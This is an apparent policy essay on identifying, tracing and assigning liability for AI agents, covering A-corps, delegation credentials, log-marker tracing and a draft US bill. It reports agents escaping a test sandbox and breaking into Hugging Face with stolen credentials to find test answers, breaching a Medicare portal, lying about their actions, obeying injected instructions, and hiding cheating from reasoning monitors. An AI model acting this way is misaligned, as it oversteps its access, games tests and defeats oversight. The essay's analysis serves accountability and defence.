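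It is hard to tell which part of a software system a goal belongs to. The caterer's three sub-agents might count as one agent because they work on one order, or as three because each has its own instructions and memory. An agent can also copy itself halfway through a job, or continue after its developer has replaced the model it runs on.

This came up in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack. A court could hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether that was one agent or 700, but it would have to decide before it could punish the agents themselves.

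Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the counting problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses that he owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret key, with which it can spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts in its name.
3. The manager gives sub-agents digital tokens with narrower powers, such as authority to spend up to $100.
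4. The law treats whatever an AI does with the key or a token as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp pays any damages.

The ownership record provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself, because AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals will lose those resources, so it has a reason to choose agents carefully. A-corps whose managers choose badly will go broke, and those that survive will behave like single agents with consistent goals.

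Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

### Objections to the A-corp

The proposal gives owners limited liability, which could leave victims with very little. If the hire firm lost $20,000 and the caterer's A-corp held $200, the firm might recover only $200. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold the owners of companies with too little capital liable, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. But few small firms would pursue a second claim over $20,000, so compulsory insurance would protect them better.

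The penalties also might not deter anything. A sub-agent that runs for one morning loses nothing when the A-corp pays damages a year later. The theory relies on a longer-lived manager to supervise the sub-agent, which is plausible for an AI that runs a warehouse but less so for one that rents chairs. The human owner can also weaken the incentive. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who disliked what the AI was doing with the money could take it all out as dividends and close the company.

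Other scholars reject companies run by software. Arbel and colleagues discuss Lynn LoPucki, who argued for banning such companies because they would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would have identifiable owners, and that governments could deny unregistered ones access to American markets and computing power. But registration identifies the owner only if someone checks that the person registered is the real owner and not someone paid to lend a name.

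Another objection is that A-corps could be unsafe. An AI might behave well until it had enough resources to stop obeying, and an A-corp would give it a lawful way to gather them. Arbel and colleagues respond that authorities could at least see and seize those assets, and that other A-corps would help defend the legal order because they profit from its stability. The point about visibility is reasonable, but the prediction about other A-corps is speculation.

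The thin half of the proposal would work without the thick half. Signed records, tokens with limits and a register of owners would help the hire firm find the caterer even if no AI ever changed its behaviour to avoid a fine.

### Who is bound by an agent's contract

The law of agency has long covered people who make contracts for someone else. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain this law using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* and apply it to software.

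If a human agent tells the hire firm that he is booking chairs for the caterer, and she has authorised him to do so, she is a disclosed principal. The contract is between her and the firm, and the agent is not a party to it. The firm can check whether she is likely to pay before it agrees to the booking.

If the agent says nothing about the caterer, she is an undisclosed principal, and the firm can hold him to the contract. The same generally applies if he says he has a client but won't name her. Riedl and Desai point out that this gives agents a strong reason to name their principals. An undisclosed principal who authorised a contract is normally bound by it too, once the other side finds her.

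The firm can also usually deal with the agent without investigating his instructions. If the caterer has given her assistant the title of purchasing manager, with matching business cards and order forms, he has apparent authority to make ordinary purchases. They bind her even if she privately told him not to make them. An agent also implicitly guarantees that he has the authority he claims, so the firm can sue him for its loss if he lacks it.

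Now suppose the agent is software and doesn't say whom it is acting for. It emails the firm, asks it to hold sixty chairs for Saturday and signs the message "Sam". The firm agrees and turns away another customer, but nobody collects the chairs. The firm could have sued a human Sam, but it cannot sue a program, which owns nothing. If the law treats the program as the caterer's tool, she made the booking herself, but the firm doesn't know that she exists. The firm cannot rely on apparent authority, because that has to come from something the principal has said or done, and the firm has seen nothing from her. The guarantee of authority doesn't help either, because the program giving it cannot be sued.

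Riedl and Desai describe bots that already cause this problem by booking restaurant tables and reselling the reservations. If the buyer doesn't turn up, the restaurant has an empty table and can pursue only the bot's developer, if it can identify them.

Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to solve much of the problem, because a shop that takes a card knows that a financial institution has checked the buyer or accepted the risk. They are right about purchases, but people can often negotiate or reserve a table without paying. Asking for a deposit would be an easy remedy. Riedl and Desai also want developers to train agents to disclose their principals, and they think courts may hold developers liable for hiding them. The nearest equivalent to the human agent's liability would be to bind the software's supplier to the contract until it names its customer.

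### Credentials that state an agent's authority

The simplest agent ID is a name or number, which proves nothing by itself because another program can copy it. A delegation credential adds a signed statement of what the agent may do and on whose authority. The caterer's agent might carry one with these terms:

- The agent company has verified the customer.
- The agent may hire chairs for up to $300 in total.
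- The authority ends at six o'clock on Friday.
- The agent may let sub-agents check stock but not place orders.

The hire firm's server would check the signature and the limits before accepting an order, and would reject a $500 order as over the limit. This is better for both sides than relying on apparent authority, because the firm sees the real limit and the caterer isn't bound beyond it.

Otsuka and colleagues explain that when one agent passes authority to another, each step may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. The sub-agent on company B's model could therefore check stock but not order chairs. Its credential would not have prevented the crash, because it allowed stock checks. A limit of one check a minute would have prevented the crash if the firm's server had enforced the limit.

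*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key, and a delegation that ties the agent to a responsible human. The key produces a "decentralised identifier", which its holder can create without a central registrar. This suits sub-agents that start and stop within seconds at different companies. But people can create thousands of these identifiers at almost no cost, so an identifier is only as trustworthy as the credential that connects it to a person.

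The record of behaviour is meant to expose a company that secretly swaps one model for another. It would give grounds for suspicion more than it would prove a swap, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

Existing standards cover only parts of this. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026 and found none that spans an agent's whole life:

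- **OAuth 2.0**, which people use when they let an app read their calendar, handles one transfer of authority well but not a chain of them.
- **SPIFFE** is ready for use and identifies running programs, but it doesn't cover what they may do.
- **AIMS**, an individual proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, combines existing standards. Its security sections were unfinished.
- **A concept paper** from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified areas to work on, without guidance on how to build anything.

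The biggest gap was in chains of delegation that cross company boundaries. The caterer's order involves such a chain, from her to the agent company's software and then to a sub-agent that uses company B's model.

### Tracing an agent after the event

Credentials can identify an agent only if it carries them. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack but did not learn from the traffic whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own test. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026), the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

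The evidence in such cases is split. The victim sees what the agent did, while the company that hosts the model, which they call the vendor, has logs that show the account. Chocron and colleagues designed a way to match the two:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. It could be an unusual reference code in a reply to the agent's email.
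2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker ends up in the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body sends vendors the marker and a narrow time window.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs and identifies any account whose session contained the marker.

The vendor doesn't have to show anyone its other customers' conversations. A string the agent has already read can also serve as the marker if it is unique within the time window. So the hire firm could still trace the sub-agent after it had stopped, if the firm's pages had contained such a string and company B had kept its logs.

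Chocron and colleagues tested two kinds of marker. The exact codes that they put into conversations and server responses all turned up in the searches. Exact codes can disappear when software summarises or transcribes a text, so the second kind uses combinations of features such as topic, tone and page layout, which a classifier can recognise. With five features in each marker, the results were as follows:

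| Setting | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Simulated hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Operators who deliberately tried to avoid tracing reduced the share found, by very different amounts in the three settings.

Even a 1.5% false-match rate would flag about 150 innocent conversations if 10,000 unrelated ones were active during the time window. Such a match can give investigators leads, but it shouldn't be enough to suspend somebody's account. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches but miss more of the real ones. An exact code is much better evidence, and it should work for someone like the caterer, who isn't trying to hide.

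The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, so nobody yet knows how it performs on a vendor's real logs. The method also cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model on his own computers. Even a perfect match at company B would identify only the agent company's account, and the agent company would then have to search its own records to find the caterer.

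### Senator Warner's proposed registry

A public register could at least establish which companies answer for which agents. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released on 29 June 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission register companies that offer agents to consumers. It would also require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let registered companies' agents act for users on the same terms as the users themselves.

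The draft registers providers rather than individual agents. A person who runs an agent only for herself counts as a provider and would also have to register. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could deregister a provider that breached its duties, which include protecting users' data and following users' instructions.

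Senator Mark Warner's draft bill would require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, according to his office (2026). The draft gives NIST 180 days to find or write standards for this, including limited-scope credentials that users can revoke. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the bill's prerequisites are not yet in place. This is consistent with the gaps that Otsuka and colleagues found in April.

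The register would help the hire firm only a little. The firm is far too small to be a covered platform, so the agent could visit its website without being registered. If the agent company had registered anyway, the firm could confirm that the company was a genuine business, but couldn't find out who the company's customer was.

Two of the draft's other rules matter more for the sub-agents. The first bars a provider from passing a user's authority to an AI system that another entity operates unless the user has expressly and specifically agreed. It is unclear whether this covers the third sub-agent, since company B hosts the model but the agent company arguably operates the sub-agent. The second requires providers to keep real-time records of what their agents do, but under the draft only the user has a right to those records, and she can have them deleted. A user whose agent had caused damage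 could order the provider to destroy the evidence. Congress should make an exception for records that a victim may need.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to an analysis by Davis Wright Tremaine that month. The law firm notes that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The hire firm holding chairs for "Sam" would still have to rely on the general law for those questions.

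### A number in place of a name

The caterer may not want every shop her agent visits to know who she is. Arbel and colleagues compare the solution to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid and the bank keeps the link to the cardholder unless legal process compels it to disclose. For AI agents, it could work like this:

1. The agent company verifies the caterer's identity when she opens her account.
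2. It gives her agent a credential with a random number, the company's own name and the limits of the agent's authority.
3. Shops see the credential, while the company keeps the record that links the number to her.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the number and the time of the incident to a court, which can order the company to reveal the name.

The number is a pseudonym, and it protects her poorly if it never changes. Shops could pool their records into a profile of everything bought under that number, and one delivery address would then identify her. The company should issue a different number for each shop, much as a drone can broadcast a temporary session number. It would also have to keep the old numbers until the deadline for a victim to sue has passed.

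The A-corp proposal is inconsistent about whether the public can find out who owns an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues want changes of ownership to be recorded publicly, as they are for land, but they also say that a credential need not reveal the owner in ordinary dealings. If anyone can look up an A-corp's number and find its owner, leaving the owner's name off the credential does little to hide it. To keep owners private, the ownership part of the register would have to be closed to the public, as the FAA's records of drone owners are.

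How much privacy the user keeps depends on how easily a court will order disclosure. Under New York's crawler bill, for example, a publisher's subpoena could expose a researcher who had done no harm. A safer rule would require some evidence of harm and give the user a chance to object before the company reveals her name. The hire firm could provide that evidence from its server logs, which show the number and the crash, but a shop that only wanted to know who was comparing its prices would have none.

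## Which identification and intent-signalling duties AI agents should carry

A court can trace an agent through its number only if some rule made the agent carry one. The general argument for such rules has four premises:

1. Strangers who deal with an AI agent must decide quickly how to treat it.
2. The right treatment depends on facts they cannot see, such as who sent the agent and what it may do.
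3. A reliable signal of those facts is feasible.
4. Those who give the signal should gain something by it.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the setting. A busy web server may have to respond to thousands of requests a second, so its owner sets rules in advance and needs any signal to arrive with the request. But a landlord who negotiates a lease with an agent by email has days to ask questions, so requiring the agent to answer them truthfully would be enough. Mistakes also tend to do less harm than on a battlefield. A shop that wrongly turns away an agent loses a sale, and the agent can come back with better credentials.

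It makes sense to require AI agents to signal facts that neither conduct nor payment reveals. A hire firm, for example, cannot see whether a customer really authorised an order, or whether the "Sam" who signed an email is a person. Other problems can be handled without a signal. A server can detect that a visitor is sending fifty requests a second and slow it down, whoever the visitor is, and a hire firm can ask an unknown customer for a deposit.

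The third premise holds for identity and authority, because a company can sign a statement of either, but it fails for purpose, because a signed statement of purpose can still be false.

The fourth premise is not strictly necessary. Bot disclosure laws mostly rely on penalties rather than rewarding businesses for their notices. But undeclared agents are hard to catch, so a duty without any reward would need very large fines to work.

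### Will only honest operators comply?

One objection is that criminals will ignore a duty to identify their AI agents, so it will burden only the people who cause the least trouble. Whether that defeats the duty's purpose depends on who else visits a given site.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 visits from AI agents, 100 of them harmful, and that 80% of the harmless agents sign their requests. None of the harmful ones do, because a signature would make them easier to trace. Harmful agents then account for 100 of the 280 unsigned agent visits, or 36%, compared with 10% of all agent visits, which would justify being wary of unsigned agents. But if the site also receives 10,000 visits from people, whose browsers don't sign anything, only about 1% of all unsigned visits are from harmful agents, almost the same share as if no agent signed.

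The objection is therefore largely right about ordinary websites. It is weaker for services that only software uses, such as a firm's automated ordering system, because the owner can refuse every unsigned request without turning away people.

Agents can also do harm when their operators are honest. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. OpenAI would presumably have complied with a duty to label its agents, but the agents might not have kept the labels on.

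### Six candidate duties

Three parties could bear these duties. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds an agent on it and offers it to customers, and the user gives the agent its task. One company can be all three, as OpenAI is when it tests its own agents.

| Duty | Closest legal model | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is a machine | Bot disclosure laws | Developer and deployer |
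| Show who answers for it | A ship's registration | Deployer |
| State its purpose and authority | The envoy under a flag of truce | User and deployer |
| Answer a challenge and stop when told | A warship's right to check a ship's flag | Deployer |
| Not feign a human or protected identity | The bans on perfidy and on misusing emblems | All three |
| Recognise the signals of others | Article 41's "should be recognized" | Developer and deployer |

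### Saying that it is a machine

Most bot disclosure laws were written for businesses that deal with their own customers and can put a notice on their websites. An agent contacts strangers through their own inboxes and telephones, where neither the developer nor the deployer controls what they see. The notice therefore has to come at the start of the message or call itself, since many people never ask whether they are dealing with an AI.

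AI agents should have a duty to disclose that they are machines when they deal with people. A website's operator would learn very little from the same disclosure, because a shopping agent and a program copying the whole site would both make it. The disclosure would mostly make both easier to block.

Developers should make disclosure the default, since there are few of them and their models are used in many products. Deployers need their own duty because the *RealityTest* experiments showed that a single instruction can largely undo that default.

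### Showing who answers for it

Registration makes a state responsible for a ship, and an AI agent similarly needs a company that is responsible for it. A name alone is not enough to identify that company. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets her AI agents improve her home internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved the connection, but nobody claims that build. If the agent had carried an identification number signed by its deployer, investigators would have been able to trace it to a company with records.

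The comparison with ships has limits. A flag state can inspect its ships and prosecute their crews, but a deployer that vouches for its own agents is supervising itself. A ship also lasts for decades, while an agent may run for minutes, and it is often unclear where one agent ends and another begins. The identification number should therefore refer to a task in the deployer's records, so that nobody has to settle how many agents carried it out.

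Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it is unclear who an agent's principal is, because the companies that train and host the model, the agent's developer and the user all shape what the agent does. The deployer is the best choice for this duty because it deals directly with the user and can demand records from its suppliers. A user who runs an agent on her own computer is also the deployer.

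Whoever answers for an agent should have to produce the records, but should not automatically have to pay for the damage. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a California law enacted in 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Courts will need the records to decide those arguments.

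### Stating its purpose and authority

A shop may turn away an agent with valid credentials, just as a commander may turn away an authorised envoy. But an agent can carry a signed credential, which proves its authority better than most envoys could prove theirs.

The credential would also help settle who is bound by a contract. Baker McKenzie explains that under a US law from 2000, a contract made through an "electronic agent" is valid as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The law leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable. That decision would be easier if the credential showed that the caterer had authorised her agent to spend up to $300 on chairs.

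An AI agent's purpose is less obvious than an envoy's. Everyone knows that an envoy has come to talk, but an agent that opens a page of chair prices may be there to hire chairs, compare firms or collect text to train a model. The user knows the purpose, and the deployer may too, but the website cannot check it.

Agents should have to prove their authority before they enter an account, spend money or make a commitment for someone. They should not have to do so to read a public page, partly because some researchers and journalists have good reasons to visit without identifying themselves.

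### Answering a challenge and stopping when told

A warship that reasonably suspects a ship of having no nationality may stop it and check its papers. By analogy, an agent would have to show its credential when a website or person asked for it, and leave when told to.

Unlike a navy, which acts for a state and needs grounds for suspicion, a website may belong to a competitor and can ask an agent to leave without any grounds. A duty to leave on request would therefore need a non-discrimination rule to stop large platforms from shutting out their rivals' agents.

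Agents also have trouble telling who is giving them orders. Cheong and colleagues explain that an agent cannot cryptographically verify who its legitimate user is and processes all the text it receives in the same way. They cite cases documented by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents disclosed 124 emails after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request. The emails contained Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records. If an agent had a general duty to obey challenges, people could easily use them to steal from it.

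When challenged, an agent should therefore have to show its credential and stop using the challenger's own system, but it should not have to hand over other information or follow other orders. A forged order could then interrupt a task but do little else.

The deployer should bear this duty and carry it out with software that the agent cannot override. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, argues in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries must lie outside the agent's reasoning. The deployer should also have to provide a monitored contact address, so that website operators can get help with an agent that ignores them.

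### Not feigning a human or protected identity

An agent that pretends to be a nurse makes people slower to trust real nurses, much as a false surrender makes soldiers slower to trust genuine surrenders. The ban on misusing protective emblems is a closer model for a rule against such impersonation than the ban on perfidy, because the emblem ban applies even when nobody is harmed. The identities that agents are barred from claiming might include doctors, police officers, aid organisations and other companies' agents.

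The law of war allows ruses, and this duty should allow their equivalent. An agent bargaining for chairs doesn't have to reveal the most its user would pay. It may also play a human character for a user who knows it is software. An agent that checks a shop's prices without announcing itself is withholding a fact, but it would be lying if it told the staff it was a customer called Jane.

Developers, deployers and users should all bear this duty, since each can cause an agent to lie about its identity. A developer can train a model that claims to be human, a deployer can instruct it to, and a user can ask it to impersonate her doctor. This is the easiest of the six duties to justify because it requires no register or technical standard, and an honest operator loses nothing by complying.

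### Recognising the signals of others

A standard modelled on Article 41 would make a deployer responsible for any signal its agent should have recognised, such as a login page, an order to leave, a hospital's digital emblem or a customer's request to speak to a human.

An agent cannot stand trial, so the duty must fall on the people who build and test it. Agents encounter far more kinds of signal than soldiers do, and some are meant to deceive them. Shapira and colleagues found that agents followed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and removed users.

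To reduce this danger, an agent could accept a signal that restricts it, such as "keep out", without much evidence, but demand proof of a signal that gives it more power, such as "the administrator has approved this". Wrongly obeying a restriction usually causes only a delay.

Some people cannot give a signal. An AI agent that sells insurance should not treat a confused customer's silence as consent just because he never said he was confused. Developers should measure how often their models miss such cases, and deployers should test the models again in the settings where they will use them.

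### Is a statement of purpose evidence of what an AI will do?

A soldier who raises his hands to surrender puts his life at risk, which is one reason to believe him. An AI agent risks nothing by stating a purpose because, as Cheong and colleagues note, it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. They also argue that honest disclosure requires insight into one's own reasoning, which AI agents lack.

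Experiments support the second point. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

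An agent's reasoning can still be useful evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning.

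That result is a reason to doubt public statements of purpose. A model's private notes may reveal its intentions as long as nobody rewards it for making them look good. But if websites admitted only agents with acceptable purposes, developers and deployers would have a strong incentive to produce agents that state acceptable purposes, whether or not those statements are true.

These models are old, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more accurately. But OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, so the problem remains. An agent that describes its reasoning accurately may still act badly. In one of Shapira's cases, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request, but granted it anyway.

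Even a sincere statement of purpose may reveal little about how an agent will pursue it. Kolt discusses an agent that has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent could state this goal truthfully without indicating whether it would deceive customers to achieve it.

A deployer's statement of its agent's purpose is more useful as a promise than as a prediction of the agent's behaviour. If a deployer declares that its agent will not collect a site's text to train models, a court can hold the deployer to that, whatever the agent intended. Limits that software enforces from outside the agent are better still, because they don't depend on the agent's intentions.

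### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

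Signed requests would probably not have prevented the breach. The agent got in through the portal's public interface without an account or password, so the server was not checking visitors' identities. A truthful statement of purpose would have reassured the portal's operators, because the portal is meant for researching medical spending.

A signature would have left OpenAI's name in the server's records, but somebody would still have had to look for it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if his company had not emailed the agency.

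The duty to recognise others' signals might have helped more. The agent's failure at the first agency was a sign that the data was off limits. If OpenAI's software had paused the task at that point until a person decided what to do, the agent might never have reached the second agency.

The incident also exposed a gap in the six duties, which cover what an agent does but not what its operator does afterwards. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

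Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind.

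A duty to report incidents should therefore set a deadline and name an office that must act on the reports. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

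The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no reporting duty yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would presumably apply to the company, so no one would have to establish what the agent intended.

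### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. SC Media UK reports that they were supposed to use the internet only to install software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in the program that handled those downloads and used it to reach the open internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and got into its servers with stolen credentials and more such flaws.

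Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who was behind the intrusion. If the traffic had carried OpenAI's name, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI and asked it to shut the agents down.

With it, Hugging Face would also have known what sort of incident this was. Once the source was known, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). A victim that suspects a foreign state might react very differently, and could even retaliate against the wrong computers.

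But the agents might well have lost the label on the way. If OpenAI had attached signatures on the approved route out of its test environment, the agents' escape would have bypassed them. The agents also presented a false identity by using stolen credentials. A rule against feigning would forbid this but could not prevent it. Identification is least reliable when an agent has escaped its operator's control, which is also when the victim most needs it. Tracing the agent through the logs of the company that runs the model is a better fallback because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

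In both incidents the agents were internal, and OpenAI was running them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Senator Warner's bill would create a register of agents offered to consumers, which might not cover internal agents like these. The duties should apply to any agent that can reach other people's systems, even if it was supposed to be blocked from doing so.

### Do people treat marked machines differently?

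Research on automated cars gives some idea of what an identifying mark can achieve. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (Fuest, Feierle and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in a driving simulator met an automated car at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change, both with and without a mark to identify it. The mark made no difference to how they drove or how they rated the car's behaviour. The researchers suggest that participants may already have recognised the car as automated because it followed the rules so strictly.

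Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied real driving in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle*. When drivers could tell that the car in front was automated, those who trusted the technology followed more closely and sceptics kept further back.

So a mark that conveys only "this is a machine" may not change how people behave, or may lead them to act on whatever they already believe about machines. Both studies were small, and neither could show how people behave after years of experience. For example, drivers who learn that marked cars always brake might start cutting in front of them.

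Sellers could exploit AI agents in a similar way. If the caterer's agent shows a credential with a limit of $300, the hire firm learns that it can ask for $299. A better credential would let the firm confirm that an order is within the agent's authority without revealing the limit.

### What compliance should earn

An operator will compare how its agents fare when they declare themselves and when they don't. Suppose each successful visit earns it $5, and websites admit 90% of undeclared agents but only 60% of declared ones. Declaring then costs the operator an average of $1.50 per attempted visit. If the authorities catch one undeclared attempt in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $1,500 to make declaring worthwhile. If a non-discrimination rule raised the admission rate for declared agents to 90%, the operator would gain nothing by leaving its agents undeclared.

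Access on fair terms is therefore the most useful reward. A government could also offer protection from enforcement, as Utah does.

Another possible reward is a presumption of good faith. If a signed agent caused damage, the website would at first treat the damage as an accident, and would contact the deployer before blocking all the deployer's agents or reporting a crime. Evidence of bad faith, such as using stolen passwords, would defeat the presumption. The presumption should cover only motive, not liability, because a hire firm whose website crashes loses the same bookings whatever the agent was trying to do.

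To qualify for the presumption, a deployer should have to verify its customers and keep records as well as sign its agents' requests, since a fraudster can sign requests too. Perhaps it should also have insurance against the harm its agents cause.

These benefits belong to people and companies. For now, an agent loses nothing of its own when it loses access to a shop. Access matters to the user, who wants her chairs, while the presumption of good faith should go to the deployer, whose key and records support it. If AI systems one day managed their own money, as Arbel and colleagues propose, access might also influence the systems.

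All of a deployer's customers share its reputation, so one careless user could cause the others to lose access. A website should therefore block the offending agent's number first, and block the deployer's other agents only if the deployer fails to act.

Agents that do not identify themselves should keep a basic level of protection. A blind person who has built her own browsing agent should be able to read public pages with it, and a website owner should have no right to break into her computer because the agent's requests were unsigned. But a deployer that signs false statements should lose the benefits of identification for all its agents, much as a ship that switches flags for convenience loses the protection of all of them.
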